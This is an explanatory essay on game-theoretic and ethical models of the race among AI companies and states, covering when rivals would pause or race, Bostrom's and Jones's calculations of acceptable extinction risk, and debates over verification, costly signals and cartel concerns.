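*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that in a stag hunt a treaty doesn't strictly need enforcement once both sides are sure of each other, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. It also argues that company leaders already think the danger is high enough to make such a treaty possible, since Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10% or more. But the formula needs the risk of the particular step that decides the race, and a leader who thinks AI as a whole has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe might give the next model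 a 2% chance. The ratio of the stakes is also a personal judgement. One commenter on the post noted that for an individual, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which makes winning worth far more.

### Two firms that can watch each other

The build-or-pause game allows a single choice, but companies can change their pace at any time and respond to their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them.

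Each firm chooses a development speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed), and its capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold marks how much capability alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady speed between zero and one, which neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. The hazard never falls as the firm gets further above the threshold, and it usually rises. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows.

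The economists focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, when neither firm is ahead, both race up to the threshold and then advance at the same rate as safety. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

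To see where the results come from, suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's own racing makes its profits grow at 40% a year, that its rival's racing shrinks them at 20% a year, and that safety moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at 10%. Racing together adds ten points of growth, so both firms prefer it as long as the hazard is below 10% a year. If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up half of its own 40% growth and gains nothing from its rival, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 20% a year.

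| Hazard from racing | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 10% a year | Only racing |
| Intermediate | 10% to 20% a year | Racing and pacing |
| High | Above 20% a year | Only pacing |

The hazard usually rises during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give an endless race the same value to the firms as the changing hazard does.

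Both firms in the example would still choose to race at a hazard of 8% a year, which gives about an even chance of disaster within nine years. Shared danger makes selfish firms cooperate only when it is large compared with the profits they could make before any disaster.

In the intermediate range, both firms do better if they pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. The economists work through a case in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its current profits if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races straight away. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make a selfish leader race.

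Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety in the example moved at nine-tenths of full speed, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 2% a year, and racing would stop being stable above 4%. Patience also helps when the hazard rises during the race, because the greatest danger comes later. Governments or donors could therefore make selfish cooperation easier by funding safety research, even without regulation. But this probably wouldn't rule out a race, because when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains stable over some range of risk however fast safety moves.

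Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own lost profits. They say that if firms gave any weight to society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer conditions under which both always race. Even a tiny concern for each member of the public had a similar effect in the build-or-pause game, so someone who thinks self-interest is enough has no reason to reject altruism.

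### Hidden models

Developers' internal models are usually better than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay, when a model is released. A firm that breaks a slowdown can race unnoticed during the delay. If keeping pace with safety means moving at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

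When the hazard is low, firms can't sustain pacing at any delay. When the hazard is high enough, they can sustain pacing at every delay, because cheating is too dangerous even if it goes undetected. In between, they can sustain it only up to a maximum delay.

The longest delay that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. In the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold and firms that discount future profits at 25% a year, pacing survives a hazard of 11% a year only if firms can see each other's work within about eight months. At 15%, it survives delays of up to about four years. Secrecy does most harm when the danger is only just large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and cautious companies may well be in that position. The economists suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, track their internal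 models.

In the model in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are stable outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

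Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, every stable outcome ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation rather than stop first, and then both firms wait.

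### Rivals of unequal strength

Real states are unlikely to be exactly level. Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing reduces a state's chance of winning, but if it still wins, it doesn't face this risk. Depending on the stakes, the two states end up in one of four situations.

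- **Preemption.** Both states race, because they fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- **Subversion.** The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause, without needing to trust each other.

The cost of losing control matters most. The philosophers' formulas give the following boundaries for two equally strong states. A cost of 1 means a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good.

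| Conditions | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and the outcome of the race is fairly predictable | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything, and the outcome is less predictable | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the benefits, and the outcome is fairly predictable | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

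Uncertainty about who would win helps cooperation because it reduces what a state gains by speeding up, and sharing the benefits helps because it makes losing less frightening.

A large lead can also help. Suppose the conditions in the table's first row hold, and the frontrunner would win 88% of races in which both sides made the same choice. If the cost of catastrophe is 4, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best to pause too. Two equal states facing the same cost would need to trust each other to pause. But if the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

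In this model, a state gives up little by pausing. If it pauses while an equally strong rival races, it still has an 18% chance of winning when the race is fairly predictable, and it faces no danger if it wins. In the build-or-pause game, a player who pauses while the rival builds has no chance of winning. States at a decisive moment would probably need a good deal more fear or trust to pause than these boundaries suggest.

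Roussel and colleagues argue that people expect greater harm from losing control of AI than they once did. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the international declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs that more people worry about the danger, but they don't show that governments now fear it more than they fear defeat. Bessent's rejection of a pause in September 2026 suggests that at least one powerful government does not.

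### Rivals who race although they know better

Economists have also found conditions in which selfish rivals knowingly run far more risk than any of them wants.

The critical-risk formula treats building as all or nothing. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead lets each player choose how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser technology is stronger in the contest that follows, but beyond some unknown point it kills everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest player. Anyone stricter than that player gives up strength without making the world safer, so in every stable outcome where players don't choose at random, all choose the same level of looseness. The player who values winning most determines how low that level can be, even if the others value winning much less.

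In Polborn's numerical example, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize. By the critical-risk formula, a player should refuse a 10% risk of catastrophe even if taking it guaranteed a win. Yet in the safest stable outcome, two rivals face a 7% chance of catastrophe when extra strength moderately improves their odds of winning, and a 42% chance when a slight advantage nearly decides the contest. It is also always stable for both to choose no restrictions.

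The rivals reach the 42% risk in small steps. Suppose both are at a level that carries a 10% risk. If one loosens its restrictions by 1%, the risk rises by about 0.1 percentage points, while its chance of winning rises by about 7.5 points. Even if the prize is a tenth the size of the loss, the expected gain is about six times the expected loss. The other player then does the same. At each step, a leader could truthfully say that the extra danger was tiny.

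Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case as long as the prize is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. With ten rivals, the 42% falls to 21%, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is less comforting about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In its model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Once the market in the model is large enough, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

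*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) explains how self-interest can lead a player to deploy a dangerous AGI. A player can deploy AGI first or let the rival do it. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to whoever deploys it, deployment costs 2, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and ruin would be a loss of 100 for each player. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 2 = −14. Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. The player deploys, though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Raising the loss from ruin to 1,000 changes the payoffs to −194 and −200, and deploying is still better by 6. The loss from ruin cancels out of the comparison because both players suffer it whoever deploys.

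Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the suicide region and concludes that even a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because greater fear of ruin would not change the players' choices. But the comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth 0, and no selfish player would deploy for −14. With these numbers, Tan's game is therefore a stag hunt, and a disaster that frightened both sides could make each more confident that the other would wait.

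In Tan's model, the severity of ruin matters again if one side thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Suppose a player gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Following then carries a 30% chance of ruin and is worth −30, so the advantage of deploying first grows from 6 to 16. It grows further as ruin gets worse. So the people who most fear a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race, if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

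### The last move

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh show that when two firms watch each other and the hazard isn't too high, they can sustain pacing whenever permanent pacing is worth more to them than permanent racing. They do this by keeping pace with safety until one breaks away, after which both race permanently. The threat works only if a firm tempted to cheat expects to survive the race it would start.

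A decisive moment removes the threat of retaliation. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Ash's point that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. The other side has no chance to return fire. Tan makes the same comparison, noting that in a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant each side is to strike first, because the victim can hit back.

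Self-interest may not be enough at the last step, where the firms play the build-or-pause game once. If the chance of catastrophe is above the critical risk, a selfish firm will hold back without any threat, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. If the chance is below the critical risk, a selfish firm will build, since its rival can't punish it afterwards. Each firm can foresee this, so each has a reason to reach the last step first. Restraint at earlier stages may then only postpone a race that both expect.

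A successful slowdown can itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the basic game, if safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%, the payoff from building while the rival pauses rises from −0.5 to 0.5. The slowdown still does some good, because each side then loses 0.45 instead of 1.35 if both race. But the temptation to cheat appears while the danger is still far higher than the public would accept. A selfish firm may therefore be more dangerous to deal with once it is less afraid of catastrophe.

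The problem is more serious if the last step would be sudden. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy, because a rival's lead of even a few months in AI could leave a country permanently behind. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that winning the race would bring such a decisive advantage. If the first builder gained only a temporary lead, its rivals could still respond, and the threat of later racing would again deter countries from breaking an agreement.

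Rivals might also act before the last step. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which each can sabotage the other. He finds that both choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Tan expects reliable verification to calm the race while neither side is close to AGI, but warns that a laggard who learns that its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first.

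### Players who reason alike

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1983 that rational players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they play only once and can't punish each other. He called this superrationality.

Suppose two players are equally rational and both know it. Whatever argument convinces one will convince the other, so they will make the same choice. In the build-or-pause game, either both pause, for a payoff of 0, or both build, for a payoff of −0.45. Each player should therefore pause, even if neither cares about the other.

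Most game theorists reject this, arguing that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's and that building has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. A player who was convinced that the rival would pause could build and get 0.5. Hofstadter answers that the rival would have the same idea, which brings both back to −0.45. Functional decision theory, a more recent approach, supports a similar conclusion by telling people to choose as if they were deciding for every similar reasoner. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explicitly sets that theory aside.

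Even if we accept the argument, it works only when the players are very similar. In the basic game, a selfish player who treats their own choice as evidence about the rival's does better by pausing only if the chance that both choose the same thing is above about 81%. Hofstadter tested his idea by asking twenty friends to make a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma for money, and fourteen defected.

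Rival AI companies are alike in some ways. Their leaders have read many of the same arguments, and Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, all signed the 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a leading company and one that is behind have different payoffs, so the same reasoning can lead one to pause and the other to race. Their leaders also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and boards, investors and governments influence what each company does.

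A company can check a rival's computing power or released models much more easily than it can check how the rival's leaders think. Public statements don't help much, because a company that planned to build while others paused would also want them to think it shared their reasoning.

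## The view that beneficiaries rationally accept more risk

Self-interest makes people cautious only if they have more to lose from a catastrophe than to gain from success. If advanced AI could cure ageing, they may have more to gain. A leader who knew the danger exactly and cared about nobody else might accept a one in five chance of extinction for a four in five chance of living many times longer than any human has. Someone who cared about all future generations could refuse the same odds. Explaining the danger more clearly would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the odds.

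### Surgery rather than roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out the first person's reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of people now alive, which surprised many readers because he had done a lot to establish extinction as a subject of study and had stressed the loss of future generations.

Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The patient might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

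His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With a chance *x* that the launch kills everyone, a person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is better than 40 as long as *x* is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97.1%. In general:

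break-even risk = 1 − (expected remaining life without AI ÷ expected remaining life with it)

The break-even risk depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33.3%, which is still above Amodei's public estimate of the danger.

This is the critical-risk formula with stakes measured in years of life. Success brings 1,360 extra years and catastrophe costs 40, so a catastrophe is one thirty-fourth as bad as success is good. In the build-or-pause game, catastrophe was nine times as bad as success was good. Differences over that ratio could explain much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want to stop.

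### When to launch

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. In the meantime they keep dying at a rate of about 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly fall in risk no longer makes up for the yearly deaths. His equations imply that a person should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

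where *m*₀ is the death rate now, *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The last two columns show how long people would wait if the risk started at 20% or 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
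| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the second row, another year of research would cut a 19% risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of the people who would have survived a launch would die during that year, so waiting would no longer help them on average. When research does little to reduce the risk, people do best to accept a very high one, because the odds won't improve much in their lifetimes.

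So far, the model gives a year of life in the thirtieth century the same value as next year. If people discount future years by 3% a year, distant centuries are worth less to them but dying soon is still nearly as bad, so the break-even risk in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after success is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises back to about 72%.

Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns, so ten more years matter less to someone who already expects a thousand. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The table adds these assumptions one at a time, with safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year.

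| Assumptions | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success also twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing returns as well | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A person who faced a 5% risk, the figure in the build-or-pause game, would launch immediately in every row of the table. The last row depends on how strongly returns diminish. Bostrom takes a fairly mild value from studies of how people trade off years of life, but their answers about ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to what they would risk for a thousand years.

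### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much faster once they can study the system they are worried about rather than its weaker predecessors. In his main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after such a system exists, at 25% a year for the following year, and slowly after that. The first 3.6 months would remove about 30% of the risk, and the first 1.3 years about half of it. The best pause therefore tends to last months or a few years.

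Suppose the system is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work cuts it by 5% a year in the meantime. People do best to pause for about nine months once the system exists. If they could also speed up its development, they would do even better to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years sooner than they otherwise would have. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

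Under this advice, a company would hurry to build the most powerful system in the world and then leave it unused for a year while its rivals caught up. Bostrom sees some attraction in a leader using up its lead this way, but notes that today's leads are short. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the computers are idle.

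The case for hurrying also depends on researchers learning a great deal in a short time from the finished system during the pause. If they learn much less than he expects, or if competition prevents the pause, hurrying will only have reduced the time they had to make the system safer.

### What a rich person would risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. The model implies that people should keep using the AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk. In the United States, a year of life is currently worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption.

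How long people would use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that satisfaction levels off faster. They measure how fast with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, people would stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, they would stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, they would never start, even with logarithmic utility.

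In his second model, there is a single risk at the start, and AI can also lengthen life. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and life expectancy doubled to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can bring only so much satisfaction, but longer life justifies a much larger risk. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", so a reduction in one can directly offset an increase in the other.

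The formula implies that even someone who already consumes $1 million a year, 25 times the American average, would accept a risk of less than 0.3% in return for unlimited wealth, if their risk aversion is 2. They would accept about 25% if their life expectancy also doubled. If this is roughly right, money alone can't explain why a wealthy founder would knowingly run a one in ten risk of extinction. The hope of a much longer life could explain it, and so could a desire for power or fame, which Jones leaves out. Taxing such a founder's profits, or compensating them for lost profits, might then do little to slow them down.

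Jones acknowledges two gaps in his model. It treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people feel that extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting while the technology becomes safer. Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds that option, and an August 2025 correction to the extension showed that pausing is best in some cases.

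### The living and the unborn

A selfish person and an altruist who accept the same facts can still disagree about how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, a selfish person of average age waits eight months. Now suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until superintelligence removes them. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 29 years, until the risk from AI was about 1%.

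Someone who gives the future a modest weight falls between them. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. These people would wait 11 years for superintelligence and still expect to live another 1,008 years.

| Person deciding | Wait | Risk of extinction at launch | People now alive who die first |
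|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, of average age | 8 months | 19% | 2% |
| Gives up a tenth of life expectancy for the future | 11 years | 6% | 24% |
| Cares only about humanity's survival | 29 years | 1% | 52% |

Acting on an appeal to future generations would therefore require a real sacrifice from the living, and a leader may fully understand the appeal and still reject it. In the bottom row, about half of the living die before the launch, and most of those could have lived for centuries after a successful one.

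Concern for other living people doesn't close the gap, and can widen it. By the same formula, a selfish young executive with 60 years left would launch only once the risk had fallen to 13%, which would take about four years. A person with ten years left would launch immediately at any risk below 48%. If the executive cared equally about everyone alive, the decision would depend on the average person's interests, and the wait would shrink from four years to eight months. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait further.

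The AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses this to argue against slowing AI down. He says people who favour delay usually treat extinction by AI like an asteroid strike that ends all civilisation, although the AIs might go on to build a civilisation as valuable as ours. Without that assumption, the decision depends on the interests of people alive today, who would lose years of medical progress to a delay. On his account, a person who puts the chance of extinction below about 15% would generally do better if AI advanced quickly.

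Much of this depends on how valuable a world of AIs would be. Barnett says that nobody knows, and that it could as easily be better than a human world as worse. But people have direct evidence that human lives can be worth living and no such evidence about AIs, which seems a good reason not to treat the two as equal. This objection doesn't affect his point about the living. Some who share that point compare a government that blocks AI research to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating, but the comparison leaves out that this surgeon would also be endangering everyone outside the operating theatre.

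Jones finds that if AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives, giving more weight to the future reduces the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations live longer too. But the second result assumes that humanity must take the risk now or never get the longer lives. If a few decades of research could deliver them at much lower risk, later generations would have good reason to want people alive today to wait.

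### People who want the world to go on

Few people are as selfish as the person in these models. Parents care what happens to their children, and many people without children would hate to see humanity end. In the forum discussion, one critic compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who would kill others to avoid dying.

Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that this covers only people already alive. Häggström cares about generations yet to be born, and the calculation doesn't account for that preference.

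Bostrom accepted in the forum discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He called it one part of a more complicated ethics, whose implications are worth working out separately. He said that a wish for the world to continue belongs in an analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he has left for possible later work. He also argued that governments act more like servants of their present citizens than like neutral guardians of everyone who might ever live. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

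The evidence on how much people care about this is mixed. One commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, but they spend far more on current voters. The reader's calculation suggests that the concern need not be very strong to justify a longer wait. Someone who would give up a tenth of an enormously long life would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which would cut the risk by two-thirds.

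It may be harder to act on such a concern than to feel it. The tenth of a life is easy to promise because the person doesn't yet have those years and may never get them. But a 60-year-old leader who agreed to wait 11 years would be accepting a real chance of dying before the cure arrived.

### Who agreed to the operation?

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence makes that choice for eight billion people. Häggström would want informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects that most people, if offered a life of a thousand years in exchange for accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would think the question absurd.

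In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, just as it helps a patient. He doesn't expect the process that settles the matter to be fully legitimate, so he is more interested in how people might improve the outcome at the margin. Häggström worries that leaders will take the calculation as permission. Bostrom can say he recommends no policy, but Häggström still holds him responsible for publishing this analysis before one that includes future generations.

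Another commenter tested the model with a lottery. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, in the now-or-never model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing a random 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of the certain killing, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants.

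Bostrom answered that he never meant the 97% as an acceptable level of risk. It is the risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, and the simple model leaves out much that matters. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. That distinction is not much help to a developer, who would be launching the system.

The model also assumes that everybody gets the same benefits. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain far more profit and glory than others, but he leaves this out of his analysis. One commenter raised the possibility that a few powerful people might get an AI that obeys them and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Those few would count this as success, but for others it might be worse than death. A leader who expects to be among the few can accept a higher risk than a member of the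 public with the same beliefs about the technology.

### What a delay would cost

Even a selfish person should wait if waiting makes the launch much safer. If the risk is 20% today and safety work halves it every year, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, while waiting 2.6 years gives about 1,270. Someone who expects such rapid progress and still refuses a short pause is either making a mistake or wants something other than a longer life.

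Longer delays would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, after which people could wait 50 years for a safer launch while facing less danger than they now face in ten. One critic objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such treatments are, even though Bostrom agrees that they would greatly change his results. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow and that new treatments might be too expensive for most of the world. He also warned that wars and pandemics could strike during a long wait, but agreed that if people became safe from such dangers, the interests of the living would favour a much slower pace.

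Faster safety research would also reduce the conflict between the living and the unborn. If safety work cuts a 20% risk by 10% a year, the selfish person and the person who cares only about humanity's survival want launch dates about 28 years apart. If it halves the risk each year, the selfish person waits 2.6 years and the other waits 7.1, a gap of 4.5 years. Agreeing on a date in between would then require far less altruism from a selfish leader.

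## The view that only binding rules and payments will hold

Nobody can check whether an executive who promises to hold back out of concern for others means it, and a board can later replace even one who does. People who hold this view therefore want arrangements that make stopping the better choice even for a selfish or dishonest leader.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they advise policymakers who accept the danger not to "give lab heads any sway". They distrust most of the executives, but their main reason would apply even to a trustworthy one. If Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, they expect that the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might replace him.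 If he succeeded, another company would build the same thing. They write that a plan that fails when one company head refuses is "no plan at all", and they want governments to coordinate a halt instead.

The first half of this argument is weaker for Anthropic, whose founders control a majority of the votes, but the second half applies to every company.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, not binding and impossible to check. Suppose two companies in the build-or-pause game, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, can each announce that they will pause. A company that secretly plans to build gets 0.5 if its rival believes the announcement and pauses, and −0.45 if the rival builds. It will announce a pause, just as an honest company would, so the rival learns nothing from the announcement.

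Talk isn't much more reliable in a stag hunt, even though both sides prefer mutual restraint. At a 15% risk, a company that has decided to build because it distrusts its rival gets −0.5 if the rival pauses and −1.35 if the rival builds, so it still wants the rival to pause and will say whatever makes that more likely.

A costly signal shows a motive because someone without that motive would not make the sacrifice. The basic game gives an idea of how large the sacrifice would have to be. At a 5% risk, a company that plans to cheat gains 0.95 by winning its rival's trust. A company that would honestly keep to the pause gains only 0.45, because it moves from mutual racing to mutual restraint. The cheat would give up more to win trust than the honest company would, so giving up money can't distinguish the honest company from the cheat. A leader who cares enough about the public to value a catastrophe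 at −24 gains 1.2 from mutual restraint, and could prove that concern by sacrificing about 1, the whole value of winning the race.

A less burdensome signal would have to hurt a dishonest company more than an honest one. If outsiders could watch every training run, an honest company would lose some secrecy and time, while a dishonest one would lose the chance to cheat.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak signal by this standard. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus in October. The writer still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If so, the law made the statement credible, which is how supporters of binding rules think trust should work.

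Someone who believes a leader is sincere may still not be reassured. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that he thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he concludes that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also argues that no reader can approach Amodei's essay neutrally, since readers who already trust Amodei see responsible leadership and the rest see a sales pitch.

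### The cartel objection

Some critics think a slowdown would itself be profitable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* allows that Amodei may have benevolent intentions but argues that established companies would gain a great deal from his plan. Each now spends heavily on training because its rivals do. If all slowed down together, each could spend less without fear that a competitor would overtake it. New rules would be hardest on start-ups, and an agreement with China would hold back the cheap Chinese models that undercut American ones.

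The article compares the plan to the government-backed trade associations that the president of General Electric promoted during the Great Depression to keep prices high. It also cites American railways, which lobbied for published rates so that each company could see whether the others were secretly offering discounts. Inspectors who verify a slowdown could similarly let companies see whether their competitors are complying. Economists call an alliance between people who profit from a rule and people who support it on moral grounds "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on selling alcohol.

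Critics on both the left and the right share this suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the liberal Washington Monthly, calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

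Supporting a slowdown that raises profits doesn't show that a company is altruistic. Those profits would still make an agreement easier to reach, because the companies would be giving up less. But they would want to keep only the profitable parts of the agreement. A cartel has good reason to limit training budgets and keep out newcomers, but no reason to give up the final step that would let one company win everything.

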